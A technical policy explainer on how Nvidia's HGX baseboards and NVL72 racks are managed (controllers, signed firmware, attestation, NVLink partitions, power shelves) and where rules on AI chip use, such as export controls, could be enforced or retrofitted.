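# Nvidia's HGX baseboards and NVL72 racks as enforcement points for AI compute governance

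## HGX boards, NVL72 racks and the idea of an enforcement point

Nvidia, an American chip designer, is the largest supplier of the processors on which companies train and run AI models. The industry calls these processors AI accelerators or, because they descend from graphics chips, GPUs (graphics processing units). Nvidia typically delivers its data-centre products as "rack-scale systems, subsystems, or modules", according to its *2026 Annual Review* (2026), so data centres rarely buy loose chips. The most important forms are the HGX baseboard, a circuit board that carries and connects several GPUs, usually eight, and the NVL72, a rack in which 72 GPUs work as one system.

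HGX baseboards and NVL72 racks both contain small management computers, security chips and low-level software that Nvidia designs. That makes them candidates for AI compute governance, the attempt to make and enforce rules about AI through the hardware it needs. An enforcement point is a component where a rule about the use of AI chips can take effect, because something there can check or impose the rule.

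### From chip to data centre

The B300 is a GPU of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation. Nvidia designs the chip but does not manufacture it. The company names TSMC and Samsung as foundries for its wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as suppliers of memory. Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit, which then goes onto a module, a small board that plugs into a larger one.

Eight such modules sit on an HGX B300 baseboard. NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed link between GPUs, connects them through switch chips on the same board, and each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes of data per second with the others. The board also carries eight network adapters, one for each GPU, according to Nvidia's *Components* page for HGX B300 clusters. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test Nvidia's products, but Nvidia designs the board.

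A baseboard has no general-purpose processor (CPU), so it can't run an operating system on its own. A server maker adds the CPU, main memory, drives, chassis and power. Some server makers sell under their own brand (original equipment manufacturers, or OEMs), and others build servers for other companies (original design manufacturers, or ODMs). For a B300 server, Nvidia asks for at least 48 CPU cores per socket and two terabytes of system memory, but it leaves room for different configurations. The server maker also writes or licenses the software for the server's separate management computer. For example, Cisco's UCS C880A M8, which has Nvidia GPUs, runs management firmware that Cisco issues under its own version numbers. Nvidia also competes with server makers by selling DGX, a complete server that uses the same kind of GPU baseboard.

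The finished server goes into a rack in a data centre, where the operator takes over. The operator is the company that runs the servers and holds their administrator passwords. It may be a large cloud provider such as Microsoft, a research laboratory, or a neocloud (a cloud company such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out GPUs). The operator does not have to own the building or even the machines. A customer who rents GPUs by the hour ordinarily has no access to the management computers.

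An NVL72 changes the division of labour between Nvidia and the server maker, because NVLink connects GPUs across servers instead of only within one. Lenovo's product guide for its version of the GB300 NVL72 lists 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two of Nvidia's Grace CPUs. Nine switch trays connect the 72 GPUs, and six or eight power shelves feed the rack, which can draw up to 155 kilowatts. Lenovo sells and services the rack and offers its own management software, but many of the parts carry Nvidia's name: the boards that hold the GPUs and CPUs, the controller for those boards, the network adapters, the switch trays and the cable cartridges that link everything at the back. Samsung supplies the drives, while Delta and Liteon make power shelves. Nvidia also supplies the CPU, which the server maker chooses in an HGX server.

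Many companies can still take part in building such racks. Nvidia has contributed key portions of the GB200 NVL72's electrical and mechanical design to the Open Compute Project, an industry consortium that shares hardware designs, and counts more than 50 partners for the newer Vera Rubin NVL72. They follow Nvidia's design, however, and how much work is left to them varies. An L10 tray, in the trade's terms, is a compute tray that arrives fully assembled and tested, ready to slide into the rack.

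The main generations now in service or entering it are these:

| Product | GPUs | Form in which Nvidia delivers it | Who chooses the CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGX A100 | 4 or 8 | Baseboard with GPU modules | Server maker |
| HGX H100 and H200 | 4 or 8 | Baseboard with GPU modules | Server maker |
| HGX B200 | 8 | Baseboard with GPU modules and NVLink switches | Server maker |
| HGX B300 | 8 | Baseboard with GPU modules, NVLink switches and network adapters | Server maker |
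| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | Rack-scale design and its main parts, which partners build into a rack | Nvidia (Grace) |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | The same, with newer GPUs | Nvidia (Grace) |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Rack-scale design with a modular compute tray that uses a circuit board in place of internal cables | Nvidia (Vera) |

Older documents give different numbers for some of these products. ServeTheHome, a server review site, described the B300 board under its earlier name, "HGX B300 NVL16", and Nvidia first called the Vera Rubin rack NVL144. The numbers in those names refer to pieces of silicon. Each GPU package holds two, so the board has eight packages and the rack has 72.

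In August 2026 Nvidia announced that production of its newest rack, the Vera Rubin, was ramping up and that racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. Nvidia continues the eight-GPU format with the HGX Rubin NVL8, which it says works with either its own Vera CPU or a conventional x86 processor. It also sells single GPUs on PCIe cards, which fit the standard expansion slots of ordinary servers. One example is the RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell Server Edition, announced in 2026. These cards have no HGX baseboard, so they lack the baseboard's controller.

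### The computers that manage the computer

Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC). The *Redfish Scalable Platforms Management API Specification* (2016), from the industry standards body DMTF, defines it as an embedded device, typically with its own processor and software, that monitors and manages a system. HGX baseboards and NVL72 compute trays add the HGX Management Controller (HMC), Nvidia's controller for the GPU board. Administrators normally reach the HMC through the host BMC, which manages the server as a whole.

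Access through these controllers and their network is "out-of-band", meaning it bypasses the server's operating system. Nvidia's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*, a manual page for the DGX B300, lists what an administrator can do this way: open a remote console, switch the power on or off, update firmware, and restore factory settings. All of this works even if the operating system has crashed or was never installed. Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service from Nvidia, instead works from inside the operating system, using a small program that the operator installs on each GPU server to send reports.

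Redfish is the standard web interface for out-of-band management. DMTF launched it in 2015 and has since extended it from ordinary servers to GPUs, power equipment and cooling. An administrator sends the controller a web request with a username and password. One type of request reads a value, and others change a setting or trigger an action such as a restart.

Firmware is the low-level software that controls a device's hardware and stays in its memory when the power is off, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Signed firmware carries a digital signature made with a secret key, and the component rejects any version whose signature fails the check. The holder of that key therefore controls which firmware the component may run. An operator can choose whether and when to install Nvidia's firmware, but cannot write a replacement that the component will accept.

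Whatever carries out that check must itself be trustworthy. NIST's *roots of trust* glossary entry describes such components as highly reliable hardware, firmware and software that perform critical security functions. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes how the root of trust verifies the first piece of firmware at start-up, and each verified piece then checks the next. A root of trust that is a separate security chip beside the component it protects is called an external root of trust, or ERoT. The DGX B300 has one for its host BMC and another for the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server's main processors.

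Attestation lets someone who does not trust a device's owner check which device it is and which firmware it runs. The device signs a statement of both with a key held in its hardware. A verifier checks the signature and compares the reported firmware with known good values. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its Remote Attestation Service describes a cloud service that makes this comparison for GPUs and returns a signed token with the result.

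### Observing, proving and restricting

An enforcement point can do up to three things for a rule-maker: observe what the hardware is doing, prove a fact about the hardware to an outsider, and restrict what the hardware can do. A component that does only one of these may still be useful, but one function cannot replace another.

Temperature and power readings are the simplest form of observation. Nvidia's manual page *Redfish APIs Support* gives the request that returns readings from all the GPU-tray sensors on a DGX B300. Weeks of power data would show whether the GPUs had been idle or busy, but would reveal little about the task they were running. An outside inspector who received the data from the operator would also have to trust that nobody had edited it.

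Attestation makes an operator's edits detectable, but for a narrower set of facts. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a certain GPU runs an approved firmware version. The GPU signs its report, and the verifier's signature check fails if the operator has altered the report on the way. The regulator learns only what the report contains. A valid signature from a genuine B300 does not by itself reveal which country the GPU is in or who is renting it.

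Restriction requires only a command that the hardware carries out, not evidence. The DGX B300's Redfish interface supports power capping, which limits the electricity the hardware may draw and so can slow its work. It also accepts a command that Nvidia labels "ForceOff", which cuts power to the whole system. Operators routinely use these controls to stay within an electricity budget or shut down a faulty machine. Both require an administrator's credentials, which the operator holds.

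The power cap also shows how easily different claims about enforcement points can be confused. Today an administrator can set a cap and lift it a minute later. Nvidia might in principle sign firmware that held a GPU to a low power limit until the operator presented a valid licence, so that the administrator could no longer decide whether to lift the cap. Someone would first have to write that firmware and get it installed. A contract or law could also require the operator to keep the cap in place on today's hardware, but compliance would then depend on inspectors and penalties.

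Different rules require different things from an enforcement point. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates checks on where a chip ends up, who acquires or uses it, and what they use it for. The management layer of a GPU server is better suited to some of these checks than to others. It has direct access to the hardware's identity and physical state, but a cloud customer's name is in the operator's business records, and the management controller's data may not show the purpose of a computation at all.

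### Why governments want a retrofit

A government that wants a safeguard in future GPUs can ask Nvidia to design one in. Nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip, so GPUs already sold would need a retrofit, meaning a governance function added without replacing the chip. The most plausible ways to do this are through new firmware or the management controllers already on the board.

Nvidia took in $194 billion from its data-centre business in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, and reported that customers had deployed nearly nine gigawatts of Blackwell systems. Sales have accelerated since, to $89 billion in the quarter that Nvidia reported in August 2026. At that pace, a safeguard in new products would soon cover a good share of the world's AI computing power, but every quarter of delay adds to the hardware that would need a retrofit.

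Export controls are the most immediate reason for wanting an enforcement point. In August 2022 the US government began requiring licences to export Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, and any boards or systems containing them, to China and Russia. In October 2023 it extended the rules to more products and countries, and to buyers anywhere whose parent company is headquartered in China. Such rules depend on where a chip is and who has it. The exporter declares both at the time of sale, but either can change soon after delivery.

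*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls it "indisputable" that buyers in China and other unauthorised countries obtain diverted chips, but says nobody knows the exact volume. In the same month C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, mapped routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reached China, including university purchases and transshipment through Southeast Asia. Members of the US Congress have responded with bills on chip location.

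CSET concluded that remotely checking chips' locations would be affordable, give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also warned that the available methods have serious shortcomings that policymakers had paid too little attention to, and it wanted physical inspections to follow up the leads. So even a well-made location-checking retrofit would help inspectors find suspicious cases but leave much of the enforcement to them.

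HGX baseboards and NVL72 racks already have controllers, signature checks and a management network, which makes them look convenient for a retrofit. However, the operator runs that network, the server maker often supplies the host BMC, and Nvidia signs the firmware of its own components. Whether the idea can work therefore depends on which of them holds the control, and over how many of the AI accelerators now in service.

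## How the management controller on an HGX board works

Administrators normally reach the HGX Management Controller (HMC) through the host BMC, so a single command can depend on three companies. The command needs the operator's password, the server maker often supplies the host BMC's software, and Nvidia writes and signs the HMC's firmware.

### The path of a command

To check a GPU's temperature in a server with an HGX B300 board, an administrator sends a Redfish request to the host BMC over the management network. Redfish gives every component an address, much as a website does for each page. For its UCS C880A M8 server, Cisco lists one address for its own BMC and another, HGX_BMC_0, for the controller on Nvidia's board. The administrator reaches both with the same login.

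The host BMC checks the login and passes the request to the HMC. Nvidia's *NVDebug Runtime Examples*, a page about its diagnostic tool for servers, gives two ways to reach the HMC through the host BMC on H100 and B200 boards. The simpler one is Redfish aggregation, in which the host BMC presents the HMC's information alongside its own. The other is an encrypted tunnel, which also requires a login on the host BMC and works only if the host BMC's software supports it.

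The connection between the host BMC and the HMC is much less protected. Nvidia's *The OOB Collector Shell Script* describes a script that an administrator can copy to the host BMC and run to collect data from the GPU board. By default, the script contacts the HMC at a private network address inside the server. It uses unencrypted HTTP and needs no password. Anyone who controls the host BMC can therefore send ordinary requests to the HMC.

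Management traffic also has its own wiring. *HGX Form Factor Specification* (Norton and Ober, 2022) describes Nvidia's design for the Hopper generation of the board, in which fast PCIe links carry data between the GPUs and the CPUs. The slower management links are a USB connection for the HMC, two I2C lines (a simple type of connection between chips) and a narrow PCIe link for the board's FPGA, a programmable chip that helps to configure clock and reset signals. The HMC is the main route to the board, but not the only one. Nvidia's collection script can use the I2C lines to check whether the HMC has started properly, and it can read some temperatures and power figures without the HMC's Redfish interface.

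In the last step, the controller exchanges short management messages with the Nvidia device. *Overview of nsmtool*, Google's documentation for a tool that sends these messages, sorts them into discovery, telemetry, diagnostics and configuration. Discovery messages identify which devices are present, telemetry messages fetch readings such as the temperature, and configuration messages change settings. The GPU's answer returns to the administrator through the HMC and the host BMC. A request about an NVLink switch chip takes the same route until the last step.

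### What an administrator can read and change

Most requests only read information. Nvidia's collection script returns the board's inventory, firmware versions, component health, event logs, and measurements of temperature, power, energy use and voltage. According to Nvidia, the DGX B300's host BMC also displays an identifier for each GPU and the version of its VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. An inspector could use the identifiers to match GPUs with sales records.

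Cisco suggests that operators start by collecting sensor readings every 30 to 60 seconds. Its server can also compile averages and maximums into telemetry reports at intervals of ten minutes or more. Readings this infrequent would miss most of what happened within a long job, since a training step often takes only seconds.

Gaps in the data can have innocent causes. Dell's host BMC, the iDRAC, does not list an HGX H100 board while the server is off, which Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail* describes as intended behaviour. On the DGX H100 and H200, resetting the host BMC can also restart the HMC, which briefly delays readings from the GPU board. Nvidia's *Known Issues* page for those servers warns that, in rare cases, the firmware list is wrong while the server is starting. An inspector who treated every gap as concealment would accuse many honest operators. Cisco advises administrators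 to record missing data as "Unknown, not OK", which would be a sensible rule for inspectors too.

Other requests change how the board behaves. On the DGX B300, an administrator can look up a GPU's power limit and set a power cap. AMI, which supplies BMC firmware to server makers, sells an add-on for managing Nvidia's boards. AMI's *NVIDIA GPGPU Accelerator Pack* (2024) lists power capping and enabling or disabling devices among its functions. Disabling a GPU would stop its work. AMI offers both functions as tools for the administrator.

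An administrator can also restart the server or the host BMC, but Nvidia has withheld some similar commands for the HMC. According to Nvidia's DGX B300 manual, the HMC does not support a forced restart, graceful restart or graceful shutdown, "for security reasons". These commands would have let an administrator restart or shut down only the HMC, though the administrator can still cut power to the whole machine.

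### One firmware update from start to finish

A firmware update follows the same path as other commands but needs a valid signature as well as an administrator's password. Nvidia publishes the individual commands for the DGX B300.

The operator has to start the firmware update. Nvidia notes that firmware for the DGX H100 and H200 does not download automatically, so an administrator has to get it from its Enterprise Support Portal. Nvidia's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* (2025) lists the same portal. Nvidia advises stopping all work on the GPUs first, since activity can prevent the VBIOS from updating.

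To update the firmware on the DGX B300's GPU board, the administrator uploads a single file to the host BMC. The file's name includes "HGX-B300x8", for a board with eight B300 GPUs, and "prod-signed", which marks it as signed firmware. The administrator also sends a short instruction that names the target, HGX_0. Nvidia requires this target for every component of the GPU tray, the part of the server that holds the HGX board, so an administrator must use it even to update only the GPUs or only the NVLink switches.

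The host BMC passes the bundle to the HMC, which distributes the firmware inside it. As an indication of what such a bundle covers, Nvidia lists separate version numbers on the DGX B200 for the HMC, the VBIOS, the NVLink switches, the FPGA, the external root of trust (ERoT) and the retimers, which are chips that refresh signals on the PCIe links. The administrator can follow the update's progress as a percentage.

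An ERoT on the board checks the signature on new firmware before the protected component runs it. The GPU tray's ERoTs are separate from those that protect the host BMC and the BIOS. AMI lists updates for the ERoTs that serve the GPUs and the FPGA, and one of its methods installs the FPGA's firmware through the FPGA's ERoT. Nvidia's update tool can unpack a firmware bundle so that an administrator can look at the separate files. If the administrator changed a file, its signature would no longer match, and only the holder of the signing key could sign the changed file.

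The DGX B300 also compares version numbers and normally skips firmware that is no newer than what it already has. An administrator can override this comparison with a setting called ForceUpdate, but the firmware still needs a valid signature.

New firmware takes effect only after a restart, so an update interrupts the operator's work. On the DGX B200, most components of the GPU tray need the server to switch off and on again, but for the ERoTs someone has to disconnect every power supply, either by hand or with a remotely controlled power unit. Cisco gives similar instructions for its B300 server.

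The DGX B300's motherboard has a separate firmware bundle, and an administrator can update its components one at a time. These include the host BMC and BIOS, the ERoT for each, two PCIe switches and twelve power supplies.

On the DGX H100 and H200, however, Nvidia states that an operator cannot update the GPUs alone and must install firmware for the entire GPU tray. This could matter a great deal for a retrofit, because if Nvidia added a governance function to one component's firmware, an operator who wanted the other fixes in the bundle could not leave that function out. The operator might still be able to refuse the whole bundle.

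For servers other than Nvidia's own DGX, the server maker handles part of the firmware distribution. Cisco publishes its own firmware bundle for the UCS C880A M8 and a script that installs it. The script logs in to the BMC, compares the installed versions with those in the bundle, and changes nothing until the administrator confirms. Its report lists the GPU firmware alongside Cisco's BMC and BIOS. The script handles one server at a time, so an operator with thousands of servers has to automate the process across them.

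Dell similarly issues firmware for the HGX H100 board as a Dell update package, which an administrator installs through the iDRAC. Dell and Cisco can therefore influence which release their customers receive and how soon, but they cannot sign their own versions. Some Redfish addresses on Cisco's server include the name DGX, which suggests that the server's management software shares a base with Nvidia's.

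### Differences between Hopper, B200 and B300 boards

The public evidence for a separate HMC is good for all three boards, but the type of evidence varies by board. Nvidia's *Collateral References* page lists a full specification of out-of-band management for Hopper boards, but gives only its document number on NVOnline, Nvidia's portal for partners. Readers have to piece the arrangement together from manuals, release notes and security notices.

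On Hopper boards, the HMC appears to be a separate controller from the host BMC. The board specification by Norton and Ober reserves a USB connection for the HMC, which would make little sense if the HMC were only a program on the host BMC. Nvidia's release notes also describe a fault, since fixed, in which the host BMC of a DGX H100 or H200 sometimes failed to detect the HMC after restarting, which could happen only if the two controllers were distinct.

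According to the DGX B200 guide, the HMC is on the GPU tray with the GPUs and NVLink switches, and the host BMC is on the motherboard tray. Each controller has its own firmware version. Nvidia's diagnostic tool uses the same methods to reach H100 and B200 boards, so the arrangement seems to have changed little between them.

ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA HGX B300 NVL16 is Massively Different* describes the B300 board as a break with a design that had stayed largely the same up to the B200. But Cisco's guide still shows two controllers, each with its own logs, and Nvidia's DGX B300 manual refers to an HMC. These are strong signs of a second computer, though they don't show exactly where its chip is mounted.

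The B300 board also includes network adapters, and on Cisco's machine their firmware appears in the inventory under the HGX label. In the DGX B200, the corresponding adapters are outside the GPU tray, and an administrator updates them separately. Nvidia's part of the server now includes the connections that let thousands of GPUs train one model together.

| Board | Evidence of a separate HMC | Location | Notable difference |
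|---|---|---|---|
| HGX H100 and H200 | Its own USB link; the host BMC can lose sight of it | On the HGX board | Network adapters are elsewhere in the server |
| HGX B200 | Its own firmware version | On the GPU tray | Little apparent change in how administrators reach it |
| HGX B300 | Its own Redfish address and logs | Part of the HGX system; exact position unclear | Network adapters are on the HGX board |

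The older HGX A100 does not belong in this table. AMI advertises support for Nvidia platforms both with and without an HMC, so an Nvidia GPU board does not necessarily have one. NVL72 compute trays do have HMCs, and Nvidia issues a signed bundle for those in the GB300 version.

The HMC probably runs a version of OpenBMC, an open-source firmware project for management controllers. Larabel (2024), in *Even NVIDIA Has Jumped Big On The Open-Source OpenBMC Train*, reported that Nvidia uses OpenBMC in its high-end AI servers. That report covers the servers in general, so it is only suggestive evidence about the HMC. The DGX B300's host BMC seems to have a different origin, since its firmware inventory contains a section with AMI's name. Nvidia's own server may therefore combine management software from two sources. If the HMC does run OpenBMC, outsiders could study much of its software.

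Nvidia's engineers have also written OpenBMC code that does not need an HMC as an intermediary. In April 2025, Nvidia added a way for a BMC to read a GPU's temperature directly (Aghera, 2025, *History log* of OcpMctpVdm.cpp). Aghera tested it on BMC software for a GB200 machine. Later changes to OpenBMC's Nvidia code added network statistics, such as the amount of data an adapter has sent and received.

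If Nvidia built more systems without an HMC, a governance function that existed only in the HMC would not cover them. A function in the GPU's own firmware would cover machines with or without an HMC. The HMC would then mainly deliver firmware and collect reports.

### Two flaws in the boundary between the controllers

Nvidia's treatment of two security flaws suggests that controlling the host BMC does not amount to controlling the HMC, even though the HMC accepts ordinary requests from the host BMC without a password.

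In March 2025 Nvidia disclosed CVE-2024-0114, a flaw in the HMC of eight-GPU Hopper boards. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.) Someone with administrative access to the host BMC might have been able to gain administrative access to the HMC, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025). That person could then have run code, caused an outage or tampered with data. The flaw is rated high severity, at 8.1 out of 10.

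A similar flaw appeared in newer products six months later. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025), which covers GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, has the same description and a severity score of 6.7 (medium).

In two generations, Nvidia has classed full control of the HMC by the host BMC's administrator as a vulnerability, which shows that it considers administering the host BMC and administering the HMC to be separate roles. The host BMC's administrator may request readings, set a power cap or submit signed firmware, but may not take over the controller that carries out those requests.

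Much of the gap between the two scores comes from whether a successful attack is assumed to reach parts of the system under a separate security authority. That assumption is part of the Hopper score but not the score for the newer systems. Nvidia may regard the controllers as less independent on newer hardware, or the difference may only reflect that different people scored the two flaws.

The earlier flaw affected Hopper firmware versions 1.3.0 to 1.5.0, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Nvidia fixed it in version 1.6.0, and there were no reports of attacks at the time, according to heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable*. GCVE lists the later flaw in version 1.2 for the GB200, development release 0.8 for the GB300 and version 0.6 for the B300. The low numbers for the last two suggest that Nvidia found the flaw early in those products'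 lives.

The boundary has ordinary uses, so it doesn't show that Nvidia designed the HMC to enforce rules against operators. An intruder who breaks into a host BMC should not be able to hide in a second controller, where the operator might never look. A cloud company that rents out whole servers also needs to know that one customer has not left something behind for the next.

Both flaws require administrative access to the host BMC, which is hard for a criminal to get but which an operator has from the first day. If the HMC held a governance rule that an operator wanted to escape, the operator could remove it by exploiting a flaw that ordinary customers could treat as a medium risk. The operator would also have a reason to avoid the firmware that fixed the flaw.

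An operator who took over the HMC would still lack the key needed to sign GPU firmware. A restriction in GPU firmware, which an ERoT checks, should therefore be harder to remove than one in the HMC.

### Who commands the HMC today

The HMC already monitors the GPU board, mostly for the operator. It collects readings and passes them to the host BMC. Someone who controlled the host BMC's software could alter them there, since the GPU doesn't sign ordinary readings.

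Proof has to come from attestation. Nvidia's requirements for HGX B300 servers include SPDM, a standard protocol for attestation. The HMC's role can be limited to relaying a GPU's signed statement towards a verifier.

The HMC also helps restrict what the hardware does, because power caps and other settings reach the GPU board through it. The operator issues these commands, and the documented ones do not require Nvidia's approval. The documented update process gives Nvidia no way to log in and install firmware on its own.

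Nvidia's control over the board comes from deciding which commands the firmware accepts. The blocked HMC restarts on the DGX B300 are a small example. The operator owns the server and has the administrator's password, but the controller does not offer those commands. New firmware that prevented the operator from lifting a power limit would be a much larger example.

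## How an NVL72 rack is managed and what could be restricted there

An NVL72 compute tray has the same two controllers as an HGX server, a host BMC and an HMC, but the rack around it has many more. In the DGX GB200, Nvidia's own version of the GB200 rack, the operator manages 18 compute trays, nine NVLink switch trays, eight power shelves and two management switches. A restriction could act at any of these 37 units, with very different effects on the rack's workload.

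### The controllers in a rack

The host BMC in each four-GPU compute tray has its own network port, according to Nvidia's DGX GB200 user guide (2025). The tray's firmware comes in two main packages, one for the host BMC and a larger one for the HMC. Nvidia's firmware guide for the same rack (2025) shows that the HMC package also updates the GPUs, FPGAs, ERoTs and Grace CPUs. Nvidia's package therefore covers more of the machine in a rack than in an HGX server, where the operator normally gets the CPU's firmware from the server maker.

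The operator can nevertheless use commands documented by Nvidia to restart a GB200 tray's HMC (by force if necessary), restore its factory settings, clear its event log and erase its storage. Nvidia does block HMC restarts on the DGX B300. An inspector should not rely on the logs of a GB200 tray's HMC, because the operator can delete them with a single request.

Each NVLink switch tray contains two switch chips and a small computer that runs NVOS, Nvidia's operating system for these switches. A separate BMC manages the tray out-of-band, and ERoTs protect the switch chips, the BMC, the CPU and the FPGA. Lenovo's *Management options* page for its GB300 rack lists Cumulus Linux instead of NVOS for the switch tray, but Nvidia supplies both operating systems.

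The power shelves convert the building's alternating current into direct current at about 50 volts and feed it to a metal bar that runs up the back of the rack. Each shelf has a power management controller with its own Redfish interface. In its release notes for the DGX GB300, Nvidia (2026) lists separate firmware for shelves from Delta and LiteON. Nvidia distributes these files and some carry its name, so it is unclear how much of the code each company writes. The file names for trays and switches include "prod-signed", but those for the shelves do not, which is weak evidence that Nvidia's signing key does not protect the shelves as it protects the GPUs.

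Two management switches connect everything to one out-of-band network. Nvidia's *Appendix B*, part of a reference design for GB300 clusters, allows 71 management cables per rack. That number is consistent with one cable for each host BMC, one for each compute tray's BlueField-3 (an Nvidia network processor with its own management controller), one for each of eight power shelves, and three for each switch tray.

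| Part of the rack | Number | Controller | Who supplies the firmware | Who logs in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tray | 18 | Host BMC | Nvidia on DGX racks; it can come from the server maker on others | Operator |
| GPUs and CPUs in the tray | 72 and 36 | HMC, one per tray | Nvidia | Operator, through the host BMC |
| NVLink switch tray | 9 | Switch BMC, and NVOS on the tray's own CPU | Nvidia | Operator |
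| Power shelf | 8 (6 in some racks) | Power management controller | Delta or LiteON, with Nvidia as distributor for DGX racks | Operator |
| Management switch | 2 | Cumulus Linux | Nvidia | Operator |

An administrator rarely logs in to each part separately. On a DGX rack, Nvidia's Base Command Manager software runs on a separate server, stores the passwords and can reach every controller. It can install firmware on a whole rack or switch off every compute tray. The operator runs this software too, and none of the documented procedures requires Nvidia to log in.

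Operators, however, have less freedom to choose firmware versions in a rack than in a standalone server. With release 1.0.6 for the DGX GB300, Nvidia told them to upgrade every component in the rack, including compute trays and switches, or risk "incompatibility issues and unexpected behavior" in a feature that recovers failed NVLink connections. The same release fixed a fault that could hang the GPU driver after about 67 days without a restart. Operators therefore face pressure to accept the whole bundle, as they do with HGX boards, but here the bundle covers the entire rack.

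### How 72 GPUs become one NVLink domain

An NVLink domain is a set of machines whose GPUs can communicate over NVLink. In an NVL72 it is normally the whole rack. The trays plug into cable cartridges at the back, which Nvidia's *MNNVL User Guide* describes as a passive backplane. The cartridges only carry signals, and the switch trays direct them.

The rack has 18 switch chips with 72 NVLink ports each, enough for one link from every GPU to every chip. Each GPU's 18 links together carry 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions. This layout lets any GPU reach any other at full speed, but it also makes the fabric fragile. In its partition guide for GB200 racks, Nvidia (2025) warns that if a single switch tray fails, every GPU in a one-rack system loses its NVLink connection.

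The cables alone do not create the domain. Software has to configure it each time the rack starts:

1. The operator turns on the switch trays before the compute trays. One switch tray runs the NMX-Controller, the service that manages the fabric for the whole rack.
2. A program called Fabric Manager finds the switches and, as the compute trays start, their GPUs. It sets up the routes between them.
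3. A second program, the NVLink Subnet Manager, gives each port an address and fills in the tables that the switches use to forward data.
4. Unless the operator has chosen otherwise, Fabric Manager puts all the GPUs into one default partition, and they can then share memory.

A partition is a group of GPUs that the hardware isolates from the rest of the rack. GPUs in different partitions cannot communicate over NVLink, according to Nvidia's manual for NVOS. A GPU can belong to only one partition at a time. An administrator can divide a rack into as many as 72 partitions of one GPU each, or leave it whole.

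Nvidia built partitions so that cloud companies could rent parts of a rack to different customers. The administrator creates them with NVOS commands or through a programming interface. Nvidia's *NVLink Partitioning* describes software for running GPU clouds, which also lets customers arrange their own GPUs into partitions after the operator has connected the system to the fabric. By default, this software compares the actual partitions with the intended ones every 60 seconds and corrects any difference. A regulator might want to use the same mechanism to enforce a limit on partition size, but today the operator and its customers decide what the intended partitions are.

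Partitions also generate useful records. Fabric Manager can identify a GPU by a number assigned at the factory or by its position (rack, slot and place within the tray). It reads the rack's serial number from a memory chip on the cable cartridge. Each GPU also reports one identifier for its NVLink domain and another for its partition, according to Nvidia's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers*. If the operator had not altered these records, an inspector could use them to see which GPUs had been working as a group and whether a tray had moved. The recorded position is relative to the rack, so it does not show which country the rack is in.

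### Restricting a tray, the fabric or the power supply

Switching off a compute tray is the narrowest of the three options. The host BMC has a command that cuts the tray's power immediately and a setting that keeps the tray off after a power failure. A job that uses the whole rack would hit errors when four of its GPUs went offline. The operator could then restart it on the other 68, losing about 6 percent of the rack's computing power and any work the job had not saved. Idling the whole rack this way would require switching off all 18 trays, and the operator can turn each one back on.

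A restriction on the NVLink fabric would leave all the GPUs running but limit how many could work closely together. Partitions already do this. Fabric Manager can be set to start the rack with no default partition, so no GPUs can share memory over NVLink until an administrator creates one. If Fabric Manager later crashes or restarts, the NVLink routes stay in place and jobs already using them continue.

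Leaving a GPU out of every partition might stop it from running any work, whereas putting it in a partition of its own would only isolate it. Nvidia's partition guide warns that, in one configuration, newly discovered GPUs cannot run a workload until an administrator adds them to a partition. The guide also says that GPUs that lose NVLink after a switch failure can still work on their own. These statements can both be true if a GPU must belong to a partition but doesn't need working links. Nvidia does not describe leaving GPUs out of partitions as a way to disable them, so the method would need testing before anyone relied on it.

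The power shelves control power to the whole rack. Nvidia's procedure for a full restart begins by switching them all off, which can be done in parallel over the network. Switching off only some may have no effect. Each of the eight shelves can supply 33 kilowatts and a DGX GB200 draws about 120, so four shelves can power it, and at least five would have to be switched off before a fully loaded rack ran short.

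Cutting the power is also the crudest option, because it stops every job on the rack, whether or not the job broke a rule. The waiting periods in Nvidia's restart procedure add up to at least 12 minutes, not counting hardware checks. According to Nvidia's GB300 release notes, an unexpected power failure can also, in rare cases, corrupt the database that Fabric Manager needs to start. An authority that used the power shelves to enforce a rule would therefore want to give warning first.

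| Where the restriction acts | GPUs affected | What the workload loses | Does the function exist today? | Who commands it today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tray | 4 | Those GPUs, and any unsaved work of a job that used them | Yes, as a power-off command | Operator |
| NVLink fabric | Up to 72 | Fast communication between groups of GPUs | Yes, as partitions | Operator; cloud customers for their own GPUs |
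| Power shelves | 72 | Everything | Yes, as a power-off command | Operator |

All three functions exist but, like the power cap on an HGX server, none of them binds the operator. Nvidia could most easily change that in the fabric, because it writes NVOS and Fabric Manager, which the rack needs to use NVLink. It could, for example, release a version that creates partitions of more than eight GPUs only for operators with a valid licence. A law could set the same limit without a software change, with inspections to check compliance.

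The options also differ in how easily a determined operator could replace the restricted part. The power shelves offer the most complete restriction but probably the easiest one to evade. At least two companies make them for these racks, and they deliver ordinary direct current, so an operator with competent electricians could probably feed the rack from another source. Restricting the NVLink fabric would have only a partial effect, but the switch trays would be much harder to replace because only Nvidia makes the chips.

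### A rack split into groups of eight

Suppose an operator has to divide a rack's fabric into nine groups of eight GPUs, each made up of two compute trays. The administrator would remove the GPUs from the default partition and create nine new partitions. The NVOS command for creating a partition accepts only one GPU at a time, so creating the partitions would take nine commands and adding the remaining GPUs would take 63 more. A script could do this faster through the programming interface. Nvidia recommends resetting each GPU when it joins a new partition, to clear its memory and old routes, so work on the rack would have to stop.

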